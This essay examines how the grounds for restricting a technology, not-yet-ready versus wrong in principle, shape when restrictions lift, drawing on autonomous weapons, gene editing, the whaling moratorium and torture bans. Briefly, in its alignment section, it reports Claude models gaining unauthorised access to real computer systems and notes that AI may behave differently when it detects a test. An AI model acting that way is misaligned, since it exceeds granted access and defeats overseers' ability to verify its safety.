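# Readiness objections and categorical objections to AI capabilities: how the grounds for a restriction affect when it lifts

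## Two kinds of objection: not ready yet and wrong in principle

In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it gave a different kind of reason for each. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", but objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI is not reliable enough to run them.

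People who want to restrict a technology, such as modified crops, human cloning, weapons or AI, usually raise one of two kinds of objection. A readiness objection is that the technology should not be used yet, because it is currently unsafe, unreliable or ungoverned. A categorical objection is that an act is wrong in itself, however well the technology performs. Suppose two people decline the steak at a restaurant, one because the kitchen failed its hygiene inspection and the other because she thinks it wrong to kill animals for food. They behave the same way tonight, but once the kitchen passes an inspection, only the first will order the steak. Mixed objections combine the two kinds, or rest on a principle that is binding only until the stakes pass some threshold, as with a vegetarian who would eat meat rather than starve.

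### Other names for the distinction

Writers on ethics use several names for this distinction. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, calls the complaint that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants only a "contingent reason" for a ban, since nobody proposes to deploy weapons that fail in this way. He contrasts it with arguments that do not depend on the state of technology. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, speak of "principled objections", which would stand even if every technical and political concern were resolved. In the debate over genetically modified food, the usual terms are "extrinsic" and "intrinsic". Comstock, in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, defines an extrinsic objection as one that concerns the harms that may follow from adopting the technology. An intrinsic objection holds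 that the process of making genetically modified organisms is objectionable in itself, most often because it is unnatural.

"Extrinsic" is a broader category than "not ready". For example, one extrinsic objection Comstock lists is that modified crops may widen the gap between rich and poor farming economies. A crop could do that even if it were safe to eat, and more laboratory work on the crop would not help.

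Comstock thinks a sound intrinsic objection would justify a permanent ban, whatever benefits people lost by it. He thinks extrinsic objections cannot by themselves justify even a moratorium, meaning a halt presented as temporary, because the harms may turn out to be small and the benefits larger, and only research and field trials can settle whether they do. This is a good argument against halting research but a weaker one against halting sale or use, since scientists could still collect the evidence he asks for.

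In the debate on autonomous weapons, the best-known version of this distinction comes from *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report that resulted from a meeting of independent experts held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva in August 2017. It separates ethical objections based on the limits of the technology, which may be unable to operate within legal and ethical rules, from objections "independent of technological capability". The ICRC judged that the second kind might matter more for policy, because the technology's development is hard to predict. It named three such objections: the weapons take human agency out of decisions to kill, so no human can bear the moral responsibility; they undermine human dignity; and they put people farther from the battlefield, which may make violence easier.

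In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker adds that technical objections depend on where a weapon is used as well as when. A machine that nobody would trust to pick out individual fighters in a crowded city might do well enough defending a ship against attacking aircraft. He also saw opponents of the weapons increasingly relying on objections that apply no matter what the machines can do.

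An objection can be "independent of technological capability" without claiming that something is "wrong in itself". The concern about distance is a prediction about how soldiers and governments will behave, so evidence about their behaviour could refute it, though better targeting software would not. The concerns about agency and dignity, by contrast, are categorical objections.

### The perfect-technology test

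Most objections fall into one of the two kinds depending on whether the objector would drop them if the technology worked perfectly. Skerker and colleagues use a similar test to define deontological objections, which draw on theories that sometimes forbid an act even when it would have the best results. They imagine an autonomous weapon that achieves a just cause while minimising deaths among civilians, enemy fighters and its own side. An objection is deontological if it still counts against using this weapon. Worries about whether the weapon can recognise a legitimate target no longer apply, so they are not deontological.

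The test applies to each ground for an objection, and one person may hold several. Lim quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 that a human must review any automated decision to use lethal force. Asaro's first reason was that machines will not match human performance for some time, and he added that "more importantly, this is a moral requirement". If a weapon performed perfectly, the first reason would no longer apply, but the moral requirement still would.

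An objection can look categorical but depend on how well the system performs. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is impermissible to wage war with autonomous weapons because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Skerker and colleagues, repeating a reply that two of them had made elsewhere, say that if the weapon never makes a mistake, it is mysterious why it should matter that nobody would be to blame for one. If they are right, Sparrow's 2007 argument depends on the weapon's performance. He has since put more weight on the objection that killing by machine disrespects the enemy, which greater accuracy would not obviously answer.

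Survey questions need careful wording to distinguish the two kinds of objection. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that their use is morally unacceptable. The paper notes that studying opposition that depends on outcomes would require questions that vary performance, legality or civilian harm. Without such questions, even the measure of principled opposition is open to doubt, since someone could sincerely agree with the last statement because present weapons would kill the wrong people.

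The test mislabels some other objections however they are worded. For example, an objector may be willing to accept autonomous weapons once they meet a standard that no machine can meet. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs a series of dilemmas, the last of which gives a machine two options, one of them morally better by construction. To identify the better option in every case, the machine would have to solve the halting problem, which means working out whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so a rule that an autonomous weapon must always choose rightly would rule out all such weapons.

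The ICRC report contains a plainer example. The user of a weapon that selects its own targets does not, by definition, know exactly which target it will strike, where, or when. Someone who insists that the user foresee each strike therefore rules out all such weapons, even though the objection is phrased as a concern about predictability. Both objectors could honestly say that they would accept a perfect machine, so the test classes them as readiness objectors, but the restriction they support would never end.

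A comparative standard avoids this problem. Lim cites Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who require a weapon to spare civilians, and to keep harm to them in proportion to the military gain, at least as well as "a competent and conscientious human soldier". A machine could in principle meet that standard. Whether anyone could show that it had is a separate question, and *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the common objection from unreliability for treating reliability as a simple measure that is straightforward to derive.

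The test can also misclassify people when the stakes are high. A person may refuse a technology that works perfectly and still accept it once enough lives depend on it. Because the test varies performance but not the stakes, it counts her as an absolutist. Skerker and colleagues argue that an army wrongs enemy soldiers when it sends machines to kill them, but they decline to say whether such concerns outweigh the benefits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the pressure on such a position. If autonomous weapons would kill fewer innocent people than weapons under human control, restricting them also becomes ethically problematic, and even convinced opponents have to consider whether unilateral restraint is right. Someone who yields to this pressure may still think that using the weapons is wrong, but that the alternative makes it necessary. Asking how much good the technology would have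 to do before she accepted it would reveal that her objection is mixed.

The test can misclassify objections to whoever would use the technology. The Associated Press (2026) described Amodei's concern as one about unchecked government use of AI, including surveillance that could track dissent. A system that tracked dissent flawlessly would make this worse, so the objection counts as categorical under the test. But governments can come under checks they now lack. Amodei attributes part of the problem to law that has not caught up, since US agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and someone with that complaint might relent once legislatures and courts had set limits. An objection to missing governance is a readiness objection in which the institutions are unready rather than the technology. The test should therefore be whether the objector would relent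 if the technology worked perfectly and the people in charge of it were properly controlled. Amodei's remark about the law suggests that he might, though his phrase about democratic values suggests that he would not.

### Stated and private grounds

People's public reasons for objecting to a technology may not be their real ones. Lean (2024), in *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application*, discusses the claim that technologies for cleaning up pollution will encourage people to pollute more. He warns that opposition can appear "in the guise of" this argument about consequences even when no evidence of effectiveness would change it. An objection that sounds like a matter of principle can also rest on fear of consequences. People who say that synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for new purposes, is "playing God" often cite distinct, quantifiable risks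 when researchers press them to explain. Lean leaves open whether they rejected the technology first and added the risks later, or whether some people say "playing God" because they are afraid of an accident. The difference matters because evidence of safety may reassure people who fear an accident but won't reassure those who think the act is immoral.

Governments' reasons can be just as unclear. The ICRC observed that states at the talks on autonomous weapons generally accepted that humans must keep some control, but did not always make clear whether their reasons were legal, ethical or military. An official body may also settle on the one ground its members can agree on and postpone the rest. In 1997 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission concluded that cloning to produce children was unethical on safety grounds, at least for the time being. It left to continuing debate what a successor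 body, the President's Council on Bioethics, called the "deeper and more permanent moral concerns". A commissioner who thought cloning wrong in principle could have signed that conclusion without changing their view.

The stated ground for a restriction seems to matter even if it may not be the real one. In Daily Nous' *Anthropic's Statement on the Department of War's Demands*, a post on a philosophy news site, the writer grants that Amodei's statement may be corporate propaganda but still finds it interesting. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, but they can work out from a published reason what they would have to show to get the restriction lifted. A company that has described a weapon as merely unreliable also cannot go on refusing a reliable one without giving a new reason in public, where its critics can compare the two. And officials who inherit a restriction can work from its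 published justification after the people who drafted it have left. How much published reasons constrain anyone in practice is an empirical question, and a reason that nobody ever believed may constrain very little.

### Alignment-relevant restrictions

In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. An alignment-relevant restriction limits building, training, releasing or using AI because nobody can yet rely on the system's goals or behaviour. Anthropic gave grounds for such doubts in July 2026, when it reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

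Whether a restriction is alignment-relevant depends on the reason for it, whatever its subject. Some people claim that autonomous weapons would fight more humanely than soldiers do, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* answers that current AI systems are unpredictable and may be misaligned. A ban on autonomous weapons is alignment-relevant if it rests on this answer, but not if it rests on the dignity of the people targeted. Limits on mass surveillance are mostly not alignment-relevant either, because their supporters fear a system that does exactly what a government tells it to.

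Alignment-relevant restrictions rest on the claim that AI is not reliable enough yet. This makes them a case of the readiness objection, so real or apparent progress can weaken them. A system's performance is much easier to observe than its goals, so pressure to lift a restriction may build well before the reason for it has gone. Requiring proof that an AI system will never misbehave might prevent this, but that could be another standard no machine can meet. Good test results would not weaken a categorical objection, but its supporters would have to persuade people who do not share the principle. We therefore need evidence on whether the stated ground of a restriction affects when and how it ends. If it does, we also need to know which ground would keep limits on unreliable AI in place for as long as it is unreliable, while giving the people subject to those limits good reason to accept them.

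## How the stated ground sets the conditions for lifting a restriction

Anyone who opposes a technology because it is not ready is committed to accepting it at some point. In the simplest model, that point comes when the benefit of using the technology exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm:

b > p × L

Here b is the benefit of one use, p is the probability that the use causes a serious failure, and L is the loss from such a failure, in the same units as b. If b is 10 and L is 5,000, the restriction should lift once p falls below 0.002, or one failure in 500 uses.

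Engineers can satisfy the inequality by making failures rarer or less damaging, but a rise in the benefit, b, can also satisfy it. If b rises from 10 to 50, the acceptable failure rate rises from 0.002 to 0.01. A readiness restriction can therefore end because the technology has become more valuable, even if it is no safer.

The inequality compares lifting a restriction now with never lifting it, so it omits the option of waiting. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 1 a year for ten years. Experts think there is a 90% chance that it is harmless and a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would carry a 1-in-100 risk of losing 5,000. The expected loss is 5 and the benefit is 10, so lifting the restriction now gains 5 on average. But if a year of research would reveal whether the flaw exists, waiting is better. It gives up one year's benefit but leaves a 90% chance of gaining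 9, for an average gain of 8.1. This counters Comstock's view that possible harms cannot justify even a moratorium, but only if research continues during the halt and produces an answer.

A categorical objection contains no such inequality, so cutting the failure rate from 0.002 to 0.000002 does not answer it. In the threshold version, a mixed objection, the prohibition holds until b passes some very high value, say 1 million. Below that value, the objector does not weigh benefits against harms, so a benefit of 900,000 sways her no more than a benefit of 10. Above it, she weighs them like anyone else. A restriction based on her view would stay in place through years of progress and then suddenly lose its justification.

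### Proving that a technology is ready

To lift a readiness restriction, someone has to show that p is low enough. Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has had no failures so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule. After n cases without a failure, where n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n.

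The rule comes from the probability of seeing no failures by chance. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

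To show that the failure rate is below 0.002, as in the example above, testers need about 1,500 trials without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000, and a limit of 1 in a million requires about 3 million, which would take 82 years at a hundred trials a day. One failure in n trials raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so testers aiming for 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,700 trials in total. A technology that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the 1 in 1,000 limit, it still has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

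No number of trials can prove that a technology carries no risk, so demanding such proof amounts to a permanent ban. A limit of one failure in a billion is nearly as strict for anything that people cannot test billions of times. A restriction with that limit can end only if the people judging it accept other kinds of evidence, such as an understanding of how the technology fails or the record of similar technologies.

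*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the risk of events that have not happened yet, argues for using all such evidence. The analyst expresses it as a prior, a probability distribution over what was believable before the trials, and then updates it on the results. The paper warns that using the 95% limit out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, suppose an established operation kills 1% of patients and a new one has killed none of its first 100. The upper limit for the new operation is 3%, so a surgeon who treated that as the actual risk would keep using the old operation, even if everything known about the new one suggested it was safer. The drawback of priors is that people who disagree about a restriction will probably also disagree about the prior.

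The 3/n rule also fails when trials are not independent or do not resemble real use. Running a program 3,000 times on the same input reveals little more than running it once. Or suppose 1% of real uses happen in conditions the testers never thought to create, and the technology fails in a tenth of those. Its real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but the testers will never see a failure. This is a serious problem with advanced AI, which may behave differently when it detects a test.

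### The parts of an exit condition

An exit condition that people can apply has five parts: a measure, a threshold, a judge, a burden of proof and a default rule. The rules of the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, contain examples of all five. The treaty's binding annex, the Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018), forbids commercial hunting of any "Protection Stock", meaning a population more than 10% below the level that would give the largest sustainable catch. The measure is the number of whales, and the threshold is 10% below that level. The judge is the Commission, which classifies each stock on the advice of its Scientific Committee.

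The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the same rules, hunting of a plentiful stock should not begin until the Scientific Committee is satisfied with an estimate of its population, which puts the burden on the whalers. But if a stock has stayed stable for a long time under steady catches, the Commission must treat it as fit for hunting unless there is positive evidence that it isn't, so those who want to stop the hunting bear the burden.

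The default rule determines what happens when the judge makes no decision. An open-ended moratorium continues until someone gathers the votes to end it, whereas a restriction with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless someone gathers the votes to renew it. When a simple majority is enough, the two differ mostly in the effort and attention they require. When a larger majority is needed, the default rule can decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of members support a restriction and ending or renewing it takes three quarters of the votes, an open-ended restriction will survive but one with a sunset clause will lapse.

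A sunset clause forces a body to review the evidence, which is why the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission proposed one for its ban on cloning to produce children. But an expiry date is only a guess about when a technology will be ready, and if a minority blocks renewal, a restriction may lapse while the danger remains. The body may also remove the clause. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1989) set the ban on commercial whaling in the Indian Ocean to expire on 24 October 1992 "unless the Commission decides otherwise". The Commission later replaced the expiry date with a review due in 2002, when it continued the ban without discussing when to review it again.

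### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission's worldwide moratorium on commercial whaling began as a temporary halt until scientists knew more. It has lasted 40 years, although in 1994 the Commission accepted a method for setting safe catches.

In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) preferred to regulate each stock separately, but its members struggled to agree on catch limits because the population figures were uncertain. At Brighton in July 1982 they voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, for a proposal from the Seychelles to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. The new paragraph 10(e) required the Commission to keep the zero limits under review on "the best scientific advice" and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess their effects on whale stocks and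 "consider modification".

Supporters of the proposal preferred zero catch limits to a declared moratorium because of where each would place the burden of proof, according to a congressional staff report printed in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). Under zero limits, whalers would need a 75% vote for each stock they wanted to hunt. The Netherlands proposed an amendment to limit the halt to ten years but withdrew it before the committee vote.

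Paragraph 10(e) mentions only science, but some governments had other reasons for supporting it. *The 'moratorium'*, the International Whaling Commission's own history of the decision, lists "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" beside the scientific uncertainty. During the Brighton meeting, the Seychelles conceded that Southern Hemisphere minke whales were clearly in no danger of extinction, but urged caution because estimates of their numbers varied so widely. St Lucia compared killing sperm whales to melting down Rodin's statues for dinner plates, an objection that no population estimate would answer. The American delegation's main goal was an indefinite moratorium.

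Paragraph 10(e) was a weak condition for lifting the restriction. It didn't specify how to measure recovery or how much recovery was enough, and it required the Commission only to consider a change. The Commission also judged its own restriction, and the catch limits would stay at zero if it did nothing.

The Scientific Committee then worked on the missing measure and threshold for more than eight years, past the 1990 deadline. It developed the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches from limited data. The procedure allowed no hunting of any population below 54% of its original size, and it set quotas that would let populations grow to more than 70%. The committee backed it unanimously, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. In The Independent's *Head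 of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he called the reasons political and "nothing to do with science". He added that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the moratorium, since the Commission still had to settle how to kill whales humanely and how to police the quotas.

The International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure a year later in its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), but barred its use until members had agreed on several further steps, including an inspection and observation scheme, arrangements to keep total catches within the limits, and writing the whole package into the Schedule. The demand for inspection was reasonable because even a perfect formula would give unsafe quotas if whalers lied about their catches, and the Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its own, including substantial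 numbers of blue, humpback and right whales.

Negotiators worked on the further steps for twelve years. They argued over how many international observers to place on ships, who would pay for them, and whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed so that inspectors could trace meat on sale. In 2004 the Commission's chairman proposed a package under which paragraph 10(e) would become invalid on a set date. Some governments objected to any link between agreeing the inspection scheme and lifting the moratorium, even though the Commission had presented the scheme as a necessary first step. A Japanese proposal that included lifting the moratorium failed in 2005 by 29 votes to 23, with 5 abstentions. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no further formal work.

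Meanwhile many defenders of the moratorium had changed their reasons for supporting it, or begun to state openly reasons they had held all along. Robbins Barstow, a campaigner who had addressed the 1982 Brighton meeting, drafted a statement for the 1995 meeting arguing that whaling "cannot now be justified" even if it could be shown to be sustainable (Animal People, *NGOs ask IWC to boost whale-watching, not whaling*, 1995). By 2004 Australia was seeking a permanent ban on the grounds that whaling met no human need and the killing was unacceptably cruel, according to *International Whaling Commission*, an account of that year's meeting by Powell, an official of the Australian Antarctic Division.

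The International Whaling Commission itself also raised its aims. Its *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), known as the Florianópolis Declaration, made it responsible for restoring whale populations to their "pre-industrial levels" and reaffirmed the moratorium in that context. This target is far above the 54% at which the scientists' procedure would have let hunting begin. If the moratorium could lift only once populations reached the target, it would in effect be permanent, because regular hunting normally keeps a population below its unhunted size.

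Japan left soon afterwards. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that the Commission had never properly considered modifying the moratorium, despite its legal duty to do so "by 1990 at the latest". The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial whaling in Japanese waters began the next day. In a statement to the Scientific Committee, Japan (2020) blamed some members' "zero tolerance to whaling" and promised to calculate its catches by the Revised Management Procedure. It said it would hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, which the committee had assessed as abundant. In 2024 it added fin whales, which Australia's environment department describes as vulnerable to extinction (DCCEEW, *Australia opposes all forms of commercial whaling*).

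The moratorium remains in force. At the Commission's meeting in Hobart, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries sponsored a resolution that set out a path back to commercial whaling. The resolution was withdrawn on the last day, 2 October 2026, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026), a report by the environmental news site Mongabay.

### Separating the ground from the default rule

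The voting rules would have protected the whaling moratorium even if its defenders had never come to see whaling as wrong. Changes to the Schedule take a three-quarters majority, while resolutions take only a simple one, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) explains. In June 2006 the Commission voted 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration, proposed by Japan and several other countries, that called the moratorium no longer necessary. The moratorium continued because a resolution cannot amend the Schedule.

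The defenders did not have three quarters of the votes either. In 2005, 56% of the countries that voted for or against Japan's proposal opposed it. In 2018 the Florianópolis Declaration passed by 40 votes to 27, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). At the same meeting Japan proposed new catch limits and a rule letting a simple majority change the Schedule. It lost by 41 votes to 27, as the campaign group Earth Island Institute reported, so about 60% of those voting took the anti-whaling side each time. If the 1982 decision had included the Netherlands' ten-year limit, majorities of this size would have been too small to renew the zero limits. The restriction could then have ended without any change in opinion, although governments might have bargained differently with an expiry date approaching, and whaling might not have resumed.

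The same Schedule contains a second ban, the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, which members created at the 1994 meeting that accepted the catch-limit procedure (International Whaling Commission, *Amendments to the Schedule*, 1994). Commercial whaling is illegal there "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales, so proof that a stock is healthy is not a reason to lift the ban. Japan tried and failed to abolish the sanctuary, just as it failed to lift the moratorium. The two bans had different conditions but the same voting rule, and both are still in force. This suggests that the voting rule mattered more than the ground, although the two bans overlap and many of the same governments defended both.

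The ground seems to have had more effect on whether whaling countries accepted the moratorium. Because the Commission had promised a scientific review, Japan could accuse it of breaking its word and present its own hunt as the policy the Commission should have adopted. Norway had lodged a formal objection in 1982 and was never bound. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempted it. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* still counts only these three countries as whaling nations, so the moratorium binds none of the countries whose whaling it would now stop. It may still deter others from starting, and Japan ended its Antarctic hunt when it left the Commission.

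### Predictions and confounders

If the stated ground affects how restrictions end, readiness restrictions should lift when performance improves, while categorical restrictions should last longer and, if they end, end abruptly. A regulator can relax a readiness restriction in stages as evidence arrives, permitting the safest uses first, but there is no obvious halfway point in deciding that an act is not wrong after all. Under the threshold version of the categorical objection, the restriction should also end suddenly, once the benefits are large enough.

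The moratorium counts against the prediction about readiness restrictions if we classify it by the ground written into paragraph 10(e). If we classified it by the ground that many of its defenders gave later, it would look like a categorical restriction that lasted, as predicted. Defenders of any restriction have a reason to find a new ground when the old one weakens, so long-lived restrictions will tend to acquire categorical defences whether or not those defences helped them survive. To test the prediction fairly, we have to classify each restriction by the ground given at the start and record later changes separately.

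Other differences between restrictions could produce the predicted pattern even if the ground had no effect. The most obvious is commercial value. If few people would profit from a forbidden act, a categorical ban on it may last because few will lobby to end it. A readiness restriction on a profitable technology may lift because companies want it gone, even though the technology improved at about the same time. A government that fears a rival will gain an advantage may also abandon a restriction, whatever reason it originally gave, and then describe the technology as ready.

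Ease of verification also affects how long a restriction lasts. Inspectors can enforce a complete ban on whaling by treating any commercial catch as a violation, whereas a quota requires them to count whales and trace meat. A categorical ban may outlast a conditional one because it is easier to police. Voting rules can also preserve either kind of ban, as they did at the International Whaling Commission. The most useful comparisons are between restrictions with different grounds but similar commercial stakes, rivals, methods of inspection and voting rules. Such pairs are rare, so what looks like an effect of the ground in any single case could easily come from one of these other causes.

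## What makes a restriction legitimate

The whaling moratorium shows that a restriction can survive for decades without the consent of those it most affects. Whether it is legitimate is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes two senses in which philosophers use the word. In the normative sense, a restriction is legitimate if imposing it on the people it binds is justified. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if those people accept it. A government could win acceptance for an unjustified ban by inventing a danger, and a justified quarantine could be deeply unpopular.

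For a restriction to stay legitimate, people must also keep accepting it when new evidence arrives, when a government that dislikes it takes office, and when the rewards for breaking it grow. Even a popular ban on something nobody yet knows how to do has not been tested in any of these ways. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that a social order is more stable when people believe its authority is legitimate than when they obey out of self-interest or habit. If he was right, people's reasons for accepting a restriction matter most when breaking it becomes profitable, since those who obeyed only because they had nothing to gain by breaking it will then stop.

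### Public reason and the case for readiness grounds

The main philosophical argument for readiness grounds comes from the idea of public reason, which the philosopher John Rawls developed. People in a free society disagree permanently about religion and the good life, and not only because some are ignorant or selfish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, supporters conclude that a rule is legitimate only if its makers can justify it to everyone it binds, with reasons those people could accept. Charles Larmore bases this requirement on respect, arguing that forcing people to obey a rule without such a reason treats them merely as means.

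Suppose a legislature bans heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in a way that descendants inherit. A woman who carries a serious genetic disease wants to use it to have a healthy child. If the legislature bans it because the procedure often damages other genes, she can accept that reason, since she doesn't want to harm her child either. But if the legislature bans it because it considers the human genome sacred, or believes people should not interfere with nature, she may reasonably disagree, and the state is then making her follow a belief she doesn't share.

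Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports a similar conclusion about experts. Raz holds that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on her own reasons by following that person's instructions than by relying on her own judgement. A drug regulator meets this condition because people already want to avoid unsafe drugs and can't test them themselves. But the regulator's chemists know no more than anyone else about whether an embryo is sacred, so they don't meet the condition on that question.

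Rawls limited public reason to the basics of a constitution and fundamental questions of justice, so he would not have applied it to every restriction on technology. On other matters, he thought citizens could vote according to their wider convictions. Limits on mass surveillance would probably be covered, since they concern basic liberties, while a ban on whaling probably would not. Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line clearly, because almost everything a government does affects someone's rights or resources.

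Other philosophers, including Gerald Gaus, think citizens can justify a rule to one another even if each has a different reason for it. On this view, a Catholic who thinks genome editing is sinful and an atheist who thinks it is dangerous could both have sufficient reason to accept a ban. But if genome editing became safe, the atheist would no longer have that reason, and the ban would lack a justification he could accept.

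A common reply to the argument from public reason is that safety involves contested values too. In the inequality b > p × L, engineers can estimate p, the probability of failure, but they cannot measure how many cures would make up for one death or determine whether it is fair for rich patients to receive the benefit while poorer ones bear the risk. Two people who agree that a treatment kills 1 patient in 1,000 may still disagree about whether to permit it. This reply weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because both people want to save lives and are weighing values they share, whereas someone who denies that nature has any moral authority gives no weight to an objection based on it.

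Another reply is that some categorical rules are more widely accepted than most safety standards. Nearly everyone condemns slavery, and governments that torture people seldom defend torture openly. Waldron (2004), in *Torture and Positive Law*, quotes an American federal court's observation that "all states believe it is wrong, all that engage in torture deny it". People of many creeds can derive a ban on torture from freedom and equality, the values Rawls wanted citizens to appeal to. Public reason therefore counts against principles that depend on a particular creed, not against categorical objections in general.

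A shared reason for allowing no exceptions is harder to find. *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington* (Mendus, 2012) argues that Waldron's case for an absolute ban on torture either depends on religious conviction or supports only rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that have the best results overall. Wide acceptance of a ban may also not last. In 1907 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* described torture as a matter of only historical interest in Europe, but France later used it in Algeria.

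### Bright lines and the case for categorical grounds

A flat prohibition is easier to police than a conditional one, as with whaling, and easier to agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in a passage about limits in war, reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. Enemies who cannot negotiate have to guess which rule the other side will follow, and "no gas" is easier to guess than gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, even though some of those rules might have made more sense. Schelling's question about nuclear weapons, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?", shows why a limited number would be just as hard to agree on.

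In his 2005 Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically disarmed. By the time of the lecture, no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This restraint held even though, by about 1960, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Krepon, in *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo*, quotes Schelling's remark that some military planners thought these small weapons should be exempt, but that "size was no excuse from the curse". Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, but it explains less in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the Americans and the Soviets fought enemies that had nuclear-armed supporters but no nuclear weapons of their own.

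Bright lines also help to prevent gradual erosion. In *The Human Gene Editing Debate* (2020), the sociologist John Evans describes the ethical debate over human genetic engineering as a slippery slope, with treatments for severe disease at the top and a eugenic society at the bottom. He identifies two kinds of vagueness that make the slope slippery. First, some standards are continuous. If doctors may help a patient die when her chance of surviving the year is 10%, it is hard to refuse at 11%. Second, some cases differ in ways that seem morally unimportant. Someone who approves of editing genes to prevent heart disease will struggle to explain why preventing breast cancer is different. Evans thinks academics and judges are especially likely to slide because their professions reward consistency.

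Evans distinguishes a "barrier", a limit that should hold whatever the circumstances, from a "speed bump", a condition for moving further down a slippery slope. He associates barriers with the word "ban" and speed bumps with "moratorium". A barrier is strong if the acts on either side are different in kind, as with changing one patient's body and changing the species. Evans's *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* (2021) describes even this barrier as weakened "to the level of ineffectiveness".

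A categorical ban also keeps the decision away from whoever runs the tests, because it applies whatever the results are. Under a readiness restriction, often only the developer has the data and equipment to judge whether a technology has passed. A developer who profits if the technology passes can choose easy tests or stop testing after a good result.

People can support a simple rule without a categorical objection. A country might forbid driving after any alcohol because police can enforce such a rule easily, not because it is wrong to drive after one beer. The categorical ground matters when someone asks for an exception. A driver who proves that one beer does not affect her has a reasonable complaint against a safety rule, but a similar proof would not help someone who wanted permission to torture.

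Categorical rules still need definitions, which give officials another way around them. In 2002 a US Justice Department memorandum limited "torture" to pain as intense as that accompanying injuries such as organ failure or death. Waldron thinks even looking for a precise threshold was a mistake, because interrogators would treat it as "something to work around, something to game". Schelling valued rules for being unambiguous, but that is easier to achieve with poison gas, which is mostly either used or not, than with pain, which comes in degrees. Restrictions on AI often resemble the torture case. For example, human control over a weapon comes in degrees, so even a categorical ban on autonomous weapons would leave officials arguing over how much control is enough.

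### When the rule costs lives

A rule that ignores consequences can forbid an act that would save lives. Waldron admits, in a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?* (2011), that an absolute commandment is easy to imagine but that it is hard to make sense of obeying it "even when so much of value is stacked on the other side". He credits the philosopher Jeremy Bentham with the most powerful example, in which torturing one person would rescue many others from torture. An absolutist who stresses how terrible torture is must then explain why officials should let more of it happen.

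One response is that such cases almost never arise in practice. *Heaven*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, lists what interrogators would need to know before torturing someone to find a bomb: that it will otherwise explode, that they have no other way to stop it, that they have the right person, and that torture will produce the information. If they were 90% sure of each, and the four were independent, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were true. They would also need to know that torture would not spread to other cases. Waldron thinks torture would damage the law more widely, because the ban stands for a general commitment to keep law separate from brutality.

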